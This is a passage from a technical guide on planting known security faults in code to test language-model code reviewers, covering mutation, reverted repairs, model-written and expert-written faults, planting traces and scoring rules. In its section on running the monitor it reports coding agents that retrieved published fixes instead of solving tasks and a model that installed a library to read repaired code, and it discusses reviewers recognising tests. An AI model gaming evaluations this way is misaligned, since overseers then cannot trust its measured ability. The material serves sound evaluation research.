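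FixReverter's name is slightly misleading because the tool removes any check that matches its patterns, whether a developer added the check as a repair or included it in the original code. The patterns come from real repairs, but a planted fault may never have existed in the code before.

The static analysis also can't prove that removing a check does any harm, because some other part of the program may ensure that `header` is never null. Zhang and colleagues ran five fuzzers on each altered program, three times each for 24 hours. The fuzzers reached 1,927 of the 7,910 places where a check had been removed. In 638 of them, the situation that the missing check guarded against arose. But only 219 of the 7,910 faults (2.8%) caused a crash on their own. Another 221 combinations of faults also caused crashes.

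The team wanted to compare fuzzers, and the unproven faults do little harm there because a fuzzer gets credit only for crashes. They would be a problem in a test of a language-model reviewer. If the reviewer correctly said nothing about a deleted check that the program didn't need, the experimenter would record a miss. The experimenter could restrict the test to the 219 proven faults, but a fuzzer can find each of those within a day.

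Experimenters can also plant a fault by undoing a specific repair. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) describes R2E-Gym, a collection whose makers reversed past changes to Python projects and kept the tests that failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one. This method works in any programming language, as long as the project has a good history of changes. It can't produce a kind of fault that nobody has yet found and repaired, and a language model may have seen the repair in training.

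#### Removing a guard and leaving one out

FixReverter's output is a finished program, so a fuzzer never sees that something has been removed. In a pull request, how the guard came to be missing makes a big difference. Here are two ways to plant a missing ownership check:

```diff
  def get_invoice(request, invoice_id):
      invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
-     if invoice.owner_id != request.user.id:
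-         return error(403)
      return render(invoice)
```

```diff
+ def download_invoice(request, invoice_id):
+     invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
+     return make_pdf(render(invoice))
```

To catch the second, the reviewer has to infer the rule from elsewhere, perhaps by noticing that every other invoice handler has the check.

Deleting an existing check and leaving one out of new code are both reasonable faults to plant, but they test different abilities. Planting deletions makes sense for a company worried that a coding agent will delete a check because it makes a test fail. A company more worried about developers who forget checks in new code should plant omissions. If a reviewer caught nearly every deletion but hardly any omissions, a combined detection rate would hide the difference.

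An experimenter can turn a removed guard into an omitted one by resubmitting the change that first added the function, this time without the guard. If developers added the guard later as a repair, the original change already contains a natural fault of the kind that Yang and colleagues used, and she doesn't need to plant one.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can read the application and write a fault that suits it. Asked for a subtle access-control fault in the invoice handler, it might produce this:

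```python
def get_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.company_id != request.user.company_id:
        return error(403)
    return render(invoice)
```

The check is still there, but it now compares companies, so anyone can read a colleague's invoices. A simple mutation rule would be unlikely to produce this fault, because it would have to encode that invoices and users both have a `company_id`. But the model may also produce code that doesn't compile, a change with no effect, or a fault that breaks the whole feature.

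#### How often the model succeeds

Foster and colleagues describe ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener), a system that Meta ran in late 2024 on 10,795 Android classes from WhatsApp, Instagram and other products. ACH gives the model Llama 3.1 70B a class, its tests and an example of an earlier privacy fault, and instructs it to rewrite each method with a similar bug. ACH keeps the result if the code builds and passes all existing tests, then prompts the model to judge whether the old and new versions behave differently. Meta wanted to write new tests that catch the surviving faults, but a fault that passes existing tests is also useful for testing a reviewer.

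The model generated 31,677 altered classes, and 9,095 of them (29%) built and passed. Of those, 2,246 were identical to the original, and 4,660 (15% of everything generated) were judged different using the second prompt. ACH stopped working on a class once it had a version that built and passed. It got one for 84% of the classes, a much better rate than the 29% for individual versions, though some of the versions it got were identical to the original.

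Foster and colleagues also examined 381 of the altered classes by hand. In 93 of them, the model had only added comments. One comment described a bug introduced by skipping a check, although the code had not changed. Meta now strips added comments before comparing the versions. An experimenter should do the same before showing code to a reviewer, since a comment describing a real fault would reveal it.

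The second prompt looked only for a difference in behaviour, so even the 4,660 were not confirmed privacy faults. Engineers rated about 36% of the tests that ACH had written to catch such faults as possibly or definitely related to privacy.

Llama 3.1 is an old model, but *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly low yield. It covers programs written in Solidity, the main language for contracts that run on a blockchain. Of 193 distinct altered contracts, 32 (16.6%) passed every check. The most common failure was not preserving what the contract was supposed to do. The models did best on simple contracts and on faults that consist of a small local pattern, where rule-based tools also do well. Running the models again mostly produced the same faults. The two yields aren't directly comparable because the contracts went through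 different, partly manual checks. The experiment also didn't test closed-source models, so stronger models may do better.

*CyberForge* (2026) uses agents that can work across a whole repository. In one pipeline, the agent is given a candidate function, the exact place to alter, the category of vulnerability and the format of the program's input. It plants the fault, and the changed code must pass the project's unit tests. The agent then writes a script that triggers the vulnerability, and a separate verifier checks the script. This provides the kind of proof that ACH lacks, but requires more agent work per fault. Other strategies start from past vulnerabilities with similar code, or assign each of several specialist agents one family of weaknesses to look for.

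#### Deliberate and accidental faults

A model told to write a fault may write one that looks deliberate. BugPilot tests the alternative of collecting faults that a model introduces by accident. Sonwane and colleagues ran a coding agent with Claude Sonnet 4 on 128 Python repositories under two sets of instructions. Under BugInstruct, the agent had to introduce a subtle bug that made an existing test fail. Under FeatAdd, it had to choose and build a new feature without breaking anything, and the team recorded the result as a bug if a test failed afterwards. According to a caption in the paper, if the tests still passed, the pipeline made the agent keep changing the code until one failed, so the bugs from those runs were not entirely accidental.

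The FeatAdd changes, which produced the accidental bugs, were much larger than the BugInstruct changes, which produced the deliberate ones. They touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3. The team gave the bugs to models to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 54.6% of the deliberate bugs and 41.4% of the accidental ones, and GPT-5 repaired 67.8% and 53.4%. GPT-4o repaired fewer of the deliberate bugs (13.4%) than of the accidental ones (18.5%), although the paper says the accidental bugs were hardest for all three models it tried. The models had a written bug report to work from, so these rates don't show whether a reviewer would have noticed the bugs. The accidental bugs may have been harder to repair partly because there was more new code to search.

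Sonwane and colleagues found that the accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types than the deliberate ones, and that their mix was closer to that of bugs in human-written changes. Most of the deliberate bugs involved stale shared data or changes to an object that other code was using. The instructions probably caused much of this, because they suggested trying shared state, mutated objects and shared references. The agent might have produced a different mix if the prompt had asked for one.

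The accidental method has two weaknesses for testing security monitors. First, a failing test doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an agent seems to have added a new category of data to a library, and a test failed because it expected the old list. In another, the test failed with a message congratulating the developer on improving a colour contrast. Second, BugPilot recorded only bugs that broke a test, which a team's ordinary tests would have caught. A missing ownership check would have passed unnoticed. To collect accidental vulnerabilities, an experimenter would have to let agents build features and then attack those features, as Ong and Vikati did with their 33 exploit tests.

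An experimenter who relies on faults that agents introduce by accident can't produce 20 path traversals on demand. Sonwane and colleagues expect these accidents to become rarer as agents improve, which would make the method more expensive. If she plants faults deliberately, she controls the mix and can use a good script or exploit test to prove that each fault works. She should still be wary of using the same model to plant and review faults, since it may be unusually good at recognising its own work.

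### Writing by human experts

An expert can design a fault around what the application is supposed to do. Suppose she adds a cache, so that the invoice application doesn't have to build the same page twice:

```python
def get_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    page = cache.get(invoice_id)
    if page is None:
        invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
        if invoice.owner_id != request.user.id:
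            return error(403)
        page = render(invoice)
        cache.set(invoice_id, page)
    return page
```

The ownership check is correct, but it runs only when the invoice page isn't in the cache, so once the owner has opened an invoice, anyone can read it. For the paired control, the expert adds the same feature but puts the check ahead of the cache. She also writes a test in which the owner opens an invoice and a second customer then requests it. The second customer should receive the invoice in the faulty version but not in the control. A colleague who hasn't seen the answer can run the test and look for other faults that the expert introduced by mistake.

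Experts have planted faults this way for several of the collections described earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that people inserted Magma's bugs by hand into real programs and based them on bugs those programs had once had. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, both the programs and the bugs were artificial. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues mention another collection, which contained 400 pairs of C functions, one sound and one faulty in each pair. Such short functions may be easier to judge than code deep inside a large program.

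The main drawback is the time it takes. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues cite a collection of 14 buffer overflows that took about six months to assemble. At that pace, the invoice company's 200 faults would take seven years. An expert who invents a fault in code she knows well should be much faster, because those 14 were historic bugs that researchers had to find, reproduce and document. Still, nobody is likely to produce thousands of faults like the cache example by hand.

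Experts can plant any kind of fault they can think of, including logic errors and cryptographic flaws that LAVA cannot make. But they may favor faults they find interesting, which aren't necessarily common. A written quota, like the one in the invoice company's specification, reduces this problem.

### Choosing a method

The invoice company could combine several methods. An expert could write the faults in live connections and department records, which depend on the company's own rules. A language model could write most of the others, each with a test that proves the fault. The company could recreate some missing-check faults by removing checks that earlier repairs added. Mutation would be useful for quick trials of the reviewer, but LAVA would not help with a Python web application.

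| Method | Cost | Attempts that succeed | Faults it can make | Faults it can't make, or makes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Very low, plus hand checks for edits with no effect | Typically 85% to 90% change the program's behaviour, but not all of those create a vulnerability | Wrong operators and constants, deleted statements, known misuse patterns | Faults that depend on the application's purpose; new features that lack a check |
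| LAVA | 41 seconds to 51 minutes of computing per working fault | 10% to 53%, depending on the program | Buffer overflows with an input that proves each one | Logic errors, cryptographic flaws, side channels, missing permission checks |
| Undoing a repair | For FixReverter, about 136 hours to study past repairs, then analysis and fuzzing | 2.8% of FixReverter's faults caused a crash on their own; most of the rest remain unproven | Missing or weakened checks; other past faults if the project history is good | Kinds of fault that nobody has yet repaired |
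| Language model | Several model runs, builds and tests per fault | 15% in ACH, where a model judged that behaviour had changed; 17% in smart contracts, after every check | Most kinds, including faults that fit the application | A varied mix without careful prompting; accidental faults of a chosen kind |
| Human expert | Hours or days of skilled work per fault | Depends on how carefully the expert tests each one | Any kind the expert can think of | Large numbers; kinds the expert overlooks |

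## Checking that the planted faults are real and leave no traces

With several of these methods, most attempts to plant a fault fail, and a failed attempt left in the test set lowers the monitor's score. Traces of the planting usually raise the score. An odd number or variable name may make the reviewer look harder at a change and catch a fault it would otherwise have missed. The invoice company should check for both problems before it runs the reviewer.

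### Confirming that the fault works

The easiest check is to build the program. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that 76.4% of the Java mutants that GPT-4o wrote compiled, compared with 97.6% for the rule-based tool Major. The GPT models they examined often called methods that didn't exist or damaged the structure of the code. GPT-4o also had a duplicate rate of 7.8%, while Major produced no duplicates. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it takes very little effort to build the program and compare the text of the mutants to find duplicates.

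Building reveals less in Python, which the invoice application is written in. A Python file that calls a non-existent function usually loads without an error and fails only when the program reaches that line, so the company also has to run the changed code.

The next step is to run the project's ordinary tests. A fault that breaks them would normally never reach a reviewer, and a reviewer that can run them would find it without reading the code. Passing means little, though, if no test runs the changed lines. If a test was written to protect the check that the experimenter wants to leave out, she can choose a different fault or remove that test from both the faulty version and the control, since removing it only from the faulty version would leave a trace. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* removes the tests from both versions in every pair in one group of its cases.

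The most informative check is a *proof-of-concept input*, which demonstrates a vulnerability by setting it off. For the missing ownership check, it could be a short script in which Bob requests Alice's invoice:

```python
def attack_works(client, alice, bob):
    invoice = make_invoice(owner=alice, total="913.40")
    response = client.get(f"/invoices/{invoice.id}", user=bob)
    return "913.40" in response.text
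```

The script should return `True` on the faulty version and `False` on the control. It looks for Alice's total in the page that Bob receives. If it only checked that Bob didn't get a 403 error, it would also count a handler that crashes as vulnerable.

Yang and colleagues applied this kind of check to natural faults. They ran the same input on the code before the change, with the fault, and with the fault repaired, and required the failure to appear only in the faulty version. Build failures, unrelated crashes and timeouts didn't count. For a planted fault, the three versions are the repository before the pull request, the faulty pull request and its control.

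The input needs to be run on both the faulty version and the version without the planted fault. If an attack works on both, it doesn't depend on the planted lines. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) reports 32 vulnerabilities that could still be triggered in the patched code.

Some faults need human judgement. Of Yang and colleagues' 265 cases, 217 passed mechanical checks and people judged the other 48, including race conditions, where the failure depends on timing. The invoice company would need the same kind of judgement for its lists with no maximum length, because somebody has to decide how slow a response must be before it counts as harm.

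As with FixReverter's deletions, removing a real protection doesn't always create a vulnerability. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* started with 3,688 security advisories from 2025 and filtered them for authorisation faults in web software. It found 11 patches with a protective step that could be left out and 50 with a single guard that could be reversed, but kept only 7 of the 11 and 37 of the 50. It excluded one patch that added protection in eight places because it couldn't establish that an attacker could reach the unprotected place independently of the other seven.

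### Edits that change nothing

Estimates of how many mutants are equivalent vary widely. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite a range of 4% to 39%, while *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) calls the proportion typically negligible. Wang and colleagues put it at 3.1% for GPT-4o and 2.0% for Major, but they judged random samples sized for a margin of error of ten percentage points, or about 100 mutants per tool, which is too few to settle the matter.

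The difference between 4% and 39% would matter a great deal. Suppose a monitor detects a share *d* of real faults and flags a share *f* of harmless edits. If a share *e* of the planted "faults" are harmless, the experimenter will measure

(1 − *e*) × *d* + *e* × *f*

instead of *d*. For the monitor in the invoice example, *d* was 70% and *f* was 20%. With 4% of the edits harmless, its measured detection rate would be 68%. With 39% harmless, it would be 50.5%.

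An experimenter can catch some equivalent mutants, which are planted changes that don't affect the program's behaviour, by compiling the original and changed versions and comparing the machine code. If the machine code is identical, so is the behaviour, but versions with different machine code can still behave the same way. This works best with a compiler that optimises heavily, so it would help little in Python.

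Language models can catch other equivalent mutants. Shu and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of existing code models, using half of a collection of Java mutants, and tested them on the other half. The scores for CodeT5+, one of the best, imply that it recognised about half of the 249 equivalent mutants and wrongly dismissed almost no real changes. That is accurate enough to discard some bad mutants automatically, but about half of them would remain in the test. Both halves of the collection also came from the same 19 programs, so the classifier might do worse on unfamiliar code.

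The company needs a separate equivalence check only for faults without a proof-of-concept input. A working attack already shows that the two versions behave differently, such as when Bob can read Alice's invoice in the faulty version but not in the control. A change in behaviour found by the check doesn't prove a vulnerability. The `if True` mutant, for example, changed behaviour by refusing every request.

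### Recording the host code's own faults

Before planting any faults, the company should check the host code with a static analyser and several reviewers, then have a developer examine their reports. The developer can repair each confirmed fault in both versions or add it to the ground truth. It is better not to rely only on the monitor under test for this search, because the ground truth would then omit any faults that the monitor misses.

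The record of faults will still be incomplete, so someone also has to read the alarms that don't match any fault in it. Yang and colleagues don't assume that these alarms are false, and they treat the repaired version as a control only for the fault they removed.

### Planting traces

A *planting trace* is a feature that lets a monitor detect a planted fault without understanding it. The table lists traces that could appear in the invoice company's test. The linter in the third row is a tool that reports untidy or suspicious code.

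| Trace | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Odd constants | Every planted list has a limit of 99,999 | Compare how often each number appears in faulty and sound changes |
| Change of style | The planted lines use names such as `tmp_val_2` | Train a simple classifier to tell harmless edits by the planter from developers' code |
| Leftovers | A comment mentions the skipped check, or nothing uses an imported function any more | Search the added comments, and compare a linter's warnings on both versions |
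| Unrelated edit | A change called "Add PDF download" also alters the login code | Show a developer the description and the list of changed files, and ask which file doesn't belong |
| Repository history | A later commit or changelog entry describes the missing check | Search everything the reviewer can open for the names and text of the removed code |
| Memory of public code | The reviewer has learned a published version that contains the check | Cut the function out of the file and have the reviewer fill it in |

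Ordinary numbers can become traces too, not just constants as odd as LAVA's trigger values. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examines a collection of 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. Of 116 character buffers of size 32, 115 were in non-vulnerable snippets. A detector could therefore do better than chance by learning buffer sizes, without checking whether anything overflowed.

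In the same paper, a linear classifier trained on short sequences of code symbols caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker, a neural network designed to find vulnerabilities, caught 81.8%. Both tools were set to raise false alarms on 2.9% of sound snippets. The linear classifier doesn't follow data through the program, so its success suggests that superficial patterns were enough to do well on this collection.

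#### Using a simple classifier

The company could run the same test on its own faults, but the classifier might detect the fault itself rather than a trace of planting. If every faulty handler lacks `owner_id`, for example, a classifier can separate faulty handlers from sound ones perfectly by looking for that word.

To check whether the planter's edits leave traces apart from the faults themselves, the company can have the planter make harmless edits and train a classifier to distinguish them from developers' edits of similar size and purpose. Neither group contains a planted fault, so the classifier can succeed only by using other differences, such as style, numbers or formatting. The company should use different files for training and testing, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising a file. If the classifier is right about half the time on equal numbers of each kind of edit,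 it has found no useful trace. If it does much better, the company can look at the words and symbols it weights most heavily to see what to change.

A poor result using word counts doesn't rule out traces that only a stronger method would detect. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) reports that the variable names in automatically inserted bugs can be clearly machine-generated or otherwise unusual, and a language model may detect this in some cases where a method based on word counts would not.

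#### Showing the monitor harmless edits

The reviewer itself can also read the harmless edits. Suppose it flags 20% of developers' changes and 35% of harmless changes that the planter made to similar code. The extra 15 percentage points suggest that something about the planter's edits, other than a fault, triggers flags. The same thing may have triggered some of the reviewer's detections, even where it explained the fault correctly.

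If one model writes both the faulty pull request and its control, the control already serves as a harmless edit. If a developer writes the feature and a model adds only the fault, the company needs a third version in which the model makes a harmless change of about the same size.

These edits need checking too. *StaAgent* (2025), a system for testing static analysers, used a language model to write variations of faulty programs that were meant to behave like the originals. Only 68.86% of the variations passed validation, and the model sometimes repaired the fault by accident. An edit meant to be harmless can also add a fault, so the company should put the edited code through the same build, tests and attack.

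How much a trace matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. *EvilCoder* acknowledges that its inserted bugs "undoubtedly have a pattern" that a tool could model, but argues that any good tool should find such bugs anyway, so they set a minimum standard. That argument is reasonable when a tool fails the test, but a pass is harder to interpret because the tool may have learned only the pattern.

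#### Memory of the original code

If the reviewer fills in a missing function almost word for word, including unusual names and comments, it has probably memorised the file. A match on a short, conventional function is weak evidence, since the reviewer could have guessed it. The company can then rename variables and rearrange functions in both the faulty version and the control, without changing what either does, and run the test again. A large drop in the detection rate would suggest that the reviewer had relied on memory, although the rewritten code may simply be harder to read.

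### When one model family plants and reviews

Models from one developer probably learn from similar data, so they may overlook similar faults. Monperrus (2026) raises this concern about ordinary development in *The End of Code Review*. If the same model family writes and reviews code, the reviewer may miss the kinds of vulnerability that the writer tends to produce. Monperrus gives no measurements of this effect, but recommends specialised security models for the final check.

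When a planting experiment uses related models to plant and detect faults, the reviewer's score could be biased in either direction. A model can't deliberately plant a kind of fault it doesn't know about, so the test omits that kind, and a related reviewer with the same gap scores too high. The score also rises if a related model checks the faults and discards those it fails to recognise. But when a model introduces faults by accident, as in BugPilot, a related reviewer may overlook the same mistakes and score too low.

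Yang and colleagues' results on natural faults show how hard it is to tell whether models miss the same faults because they belong to the same family. All eight models they tested, from five developers, missed the same 23 of the 265 faults, far more than expected if their mistakes were independent. GPT-6 sol missed 63 faults, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 sol missed 59 of those. If the two models' misses were unrelated, they would have shared about 28. The overlap could come from their shared family, but it could also arise because some faults are hard for every model and GPT-6 sol, the stronger of the two, is likely to miss mainly those.

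An experimenter can separate these explanations by having models from two families each plant faults and review both sets. Here is an invented set of detection rates:

| Reviewer | Faults planted by A | Faults planted by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 80% | 75% |

A weak reviewer would do worse in both columns, and a harder set of faults would lower both rates in its column, so neither explains this pattern. Model B catches A's faults at a rate 5 points higher than its own, while model A catches its own at a rate 15 points lower than B's. The 20-point difference between those gaps suggests that planter and reviewer share a blind spot in at least one family. A difference in the other direction would suggest that a model is unusually good at spotting its own family's work. Both sets need the same mix of fault types, or the difference might come from the mix.

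A reviewer may also recognise the exercise as a test. A missing Git history or a run of very similar pull requests could reveal this, and the reviewer might then search harder than usual. After the reviews, the company can mix its test changes with ordinary ones and ask the same model, in fresh sessions, which are which. If the model does no better than chance, recognition probably didn't affect the score. If it does better, it could have recognised the test during the review, but this doesn't prove that it did. Any written reasoning from the original reviews may show whether the model mentioned a test unprompted.

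### Up to nine faults in one file

*Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) planted one, three, five or nine faults per file to test whether language models stop looking after finding a few. It used 1,000 files in each of four programming languages from a public collection of GitHub code. The model Qwen2.5-32B read each file and chose feasible faults from 25 common categories in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. It then rewrote the file to include the requested faults, with instructions to keep them subtle and leave no revealing comments. Five models, including Qwen2.5-32B, had to name every category present.

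Llama-3.3-70B did best overall. Its recall (detection rate) was as follows.

| Faults per file | C | C++ | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 82.2% | 93.0% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 43.8% | 60.8% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% | 50.6% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 43.2% | 59.4% |

Pushkar and colleagues attribute the falls to "count bias", a tendency to report too few items. That may be right, but the pipeline they describe never runs the altered code or otherwise confirms that it contains the requested faults. If the planter was asked for nine faults and planted only five, a reviewer that found all five would score 56%. Failed planting could explain the whole fall in C if the success rate in nine-fault files was about half that in single-fault files. A failure rate that high is speculative, but a model that has to fit nine faults into one file seems likely to plant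 fewer than requested.

The Python results also raise doubts about the planting. On single-fault files, four of the five models had recall between 47% and 55%, a much narrower range than in the other languages. This could be because about half of those faults didn't exist, though the models may also have found the same faults difficult. Pushkar and colleagues suggest that several faults together might trigger stronger associations in the model, or that it reports more readily in dense Python files. The mix of faults could also have changed as the planter added more of them. The fifth model, Mistral-Small-3.2, had 94.8% recall on single-fault Python files, but all four of its Python rows match its C rows to the last decimal place, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

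Precision, the share of reported categories that match the record of planted faults, is almost always close to 100%. Pushkar and colleagues assumed that the original files were free of vulnerabilities, and warn that their scoring would count a correct report of an older fault as a false alarm. The high precision is therefore surprising, because real GitHub files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens probably contained some faults already. The planted faults may have been so conspicuous that the models named nothing else, or the scoring may have dropped reports that didn't match the record. Results for the unaltered files would help to distinguish these explanations. The paper lists clean files as part of the dataset, but its results tables don't cover them.

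Qwen2.5-32B, which planted the faults, had the lowest recall of the five reviewers in all 16 combinations of language and fault count. It may tend to miss the kinds of faults it plants, or it may just be the weakest reviewer. Because the experiment used only one planter, the results don't distinguish between these explanations. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of files, giving 40,000 in the abstract and roughly 16,000 in the description of the method. The smaller number matches 1,000 files for each of the 16 combinations.

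The models are now old, but whether a reviewer stops early still matters to anyone who plants several faults per file. A better test would confirm each fault with a proof-of-concept input, then show the reviewer that fault once alone and once among eight others. Failed planting or a different mix of faults couldn't then explain any difference in how often the reviewer reports that fault.

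## Running the monitor and deciding what counts as a detection

The invoice company now has to run the reviewer on its 200 faulty and 300 sound changes and score the answers. How it does this can change the detection rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same faults and model.

### Fair conditions for a run

The reviewer should have the same prompt, tools and settings in the test as in daily use. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 sol in two OpenAI programs. With Codex CLI, a general coding tool, it found 55.8% of their natural faults. With Codex Security, a plugin made for security reviews, it found 47.5%, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 did better in Anthropic's security program than in a general tool. A detection rate therefore applies to a model running in a particular program. This is a good reason to test the live reviewer's prompt word for word,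 as Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) did at Airbnb in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*.

The prompt shouldn't contain any hint that a particular change has a fault. Even small differences in wording can affect the results. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), models reported fewer vulnerabilities when the prompt stressed the benefit of keeping the development pipeline moving, while a warning about security breaches made little difference. If the company's everyday prompt includes an instruction not to hold up releases, the test prompt should include it too.

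An agent with a command line and a network connection may also be able to look up the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain used a model to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair known bugs in public projects. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the published repair instead of working it out. Sealing the Git history and restricting web access cut the success rate from 87.1% to 73.0%. Because the rate fell by only about 14 points, the agent could evidently repair many of those bugs without looking up the answer. Reviewing code is a different task, but a reviewer could consult the same sources.

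Blocking the web isn't always enough. CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had used a package manager to install the newest release of a library and read the repaired code. Cursor's restricted setup still allowed access to package registries, which may leave that route open. CAISI also found that agents had discovered a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. In the invoice company's test, the answer might be on another branch, in an installed copy of the application, or in the script that proves the fault. The company should remove all of these before the run and search the reviewer's command log afterwards for attempts to find them.

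If the everyday reviewer uses the Git history, removing all of it takes away information the reviewer normally has. The company can instead keep the commits from before the pull request and delete all later ones. The reviewer could then still learn from the history that every other invoice handler has an ownership check, but it couldn't find the control.

The company should also shuffle the faulty changes and their controls, and make sure that branch names and descriptions don't reveal which is which.

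#### Repeated runs

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python imaging library, by a system that relies on a language-model agent. The number of findings per scan was fairly steady, between 125 and 147, but the findings themselves varied. The ten scans produced 243 different findings in total, of which only 56 appeared in every scan and 55 appeared in just one.

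Findings that match a known fault may be more consistent across runs than other findings. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the known faults that models found appeared in all five runs, compared with only 14% of their other findings. The known faults were ones that Snyk's own static analyser reports, so they may be unusually easy to recognise. The invoice company can't assume that its reviewer would be as consistent at finding a missing check.

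If the company will review each pull request once, it should run the test several times and average the detection rates. Counting a fault as found if any run reports it would overstate how often a single review finds faults. A fault that the reviewer has a 50% chance of finding in each run has a 97% chance of being found at least once in five independent runs. False alarms also accumulate, so a sound change with a 20% chance of an alarm in each run would have a 67% chance of at least one in five.

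#### Empty and failed outputs

An empty report on a faulty change is a miss. Yang and colleagues also counted a run as a miss if it timed out, crashed, or returned something that the scoring program couldn't read. This is reasonable because the developer gets no warning either way. This choice can lower the score. Anthropic's security program completed 260 of the 265 cases, and Opus 5.5 found 81.5% of the faults in those. Counting the other five as misses gives 80.0%.

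If the reviewer crashed on a sound change, the crash would look like a correct decision to raise no alarm. A reviewer that crashed every time would have a false-alarm rate of 0%. The company should therefore report the number of failed runs separately for faulty and sound changes. It should retry a failed run only if the everyday reviewer would retry it.

### Four ways to score one report

Take the expert's cache fault, in which the handler skips its ownership check if the invoice page is already in the cache. The company's record places the fault at line 2, where the handler fetches a stored page without checking who is asking. It classifies the fault as CWE-639, which covers cases where a user reaches someone else's data by changing an identifier. Suppose the reviewer returns this report:

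> Line 2 has a CWE-639 vulnerability. The invoice number comes from the web address, and invoice numbers are sequential, so an attacker can guess another customer's number and read the invoice. The suggested fix is to use long random identifiers.

The report has the right line and the right CWE, but it doesn't mention the cache or notice that the handler can skip the ownership check. A developer who followed its advice would make invoices harder to guess, but anyone who had kept a link to one could still read it. Now compare a second report on the same code:

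> Line 8 contains CWE-524 (sensitive information in a cache). Once the owner has opened an invoice, anyone can read the stored page, because the ownership check runs only when the cache is empty.

This one explains the fault correctly, although it cites the line that stores the page, not the one that fetches it, and gives a different CWE number. Here is how four scoring rules treat the two reports:

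| Rule | Guessable-number report | Cache report |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | Detected | Detected |
| Right file or line | Detected | Detected by file, missed by exact line |
| Right CWE | Detected | Missed |
| Right mechanism | Missed | Detected |

Counting any alarm as a detection is enough for a basic check that warnings reach developers. It is a poor way to measure what a reviewer understands, because an alarm about something other than the planted fault also counts. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* therefore scores the decision to block a change separately from the explanation of its fault.

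Scoring by file or line takes little effort and needs no judgement, but it rewards a reviewer for flagging the right code for any reason. In a small pull request, that may be the only code there is to flag. Scoring by CWE number has a different problem, because one fault can fit several categories. The choice between scoring yes-or-no verdicts and scoring CWEs made a large difference in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026). Four models judged 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C functions. Their verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, not far from guessing, but their recall for the correct CWE was only 3% to 16%.

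A monitor can give the right verdict and CWE but the wrong mechanism. Hu and colleagues give an example in which a program releases a record from memory and then reads its name for a log entry. A model correctly identified this as a use-after-free, but attributed the release to an earlier function that an outdated comment wrongly described as releasing the record. A second model, asked to judge the explanation, relied on the same comment and accepted it.

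The mechanism rule gives the most useful detection rate for the invoice company, but it requires a decision about how complete an explanation must be. *Beyond True or False* (2026) rejects an explanation that names the wrong check or variable, leaves out an essential link between cause and effect, or is too generic, but it doesn't require every intermediate step to be right. This threshold seems sensible, since a developer can repair the cache fault without a perfect account of how the page got there.

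A report that flags a faulty line for the wrong reason may still identify a real weakness. *SBVUL* (2026) counts such a report as both a missed fault and a false alarm. The report about guessable invoice numbers clearly missed the planted fault, but sequential numbers might be a weakness worth repairing. The company should count the miss and have a developer decide separately whether the report was a false alarm.

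### How SecPRBench marks its reports

Reading every explanation takes time, so evaluators often use a second language model as the judge. *SecPRBench*, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, does this on a large scale. Its faults occurred naturally, but its scoring would work equally well for planted ones.

The 265 historical changes come from nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust. Yang and colleagues began with more than 7,000 security records, selected repairs from January 2025 to June 2026, and had an agent trace each fault to the change that introduced it. For each faulty change, they made a *repaired companion*, which combines the original change with the later repair. Experimenters who plant faults themselves can skip most of this work.

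Each model reviewed the change in an isolated container, with an hour to finish. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, then received the model's findings, an excerpt of the change, and a reference explanation of the fault. It worked in three steps:

1. Before assessing the findings, it wrote three to six conditions that distinguish the fault from similar ones nearby. These cover matters such as what triggers the fault, which operation becomes unsafe, and which protection is missing.
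2. It checked whether at least one finding met those conditions.
3. It checked that the fault was present in the code under review and that nothing else in the change prevented it.

For the cache fault, the conditions might be that the owner has already opened the invoice, the handler returns the stored page, and no ownership check runs on that path. The report about guessable numbers would fail at step 2.

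The third step is there because agents often wrote nearly identical findings for a faulty change and its repaired version, naming the same function and type of vulnerability in both.

#### Can the judge be trusted?

Yang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the reports. It agreed with Opus on 96.9% of 2,143 non-empty reports on faulty changes. The team examined 25 randomly chosen agreements and found both judges right in all of them. In 25 of the disagreements, the team sided with Opus 21 times and with Sonnet four times.

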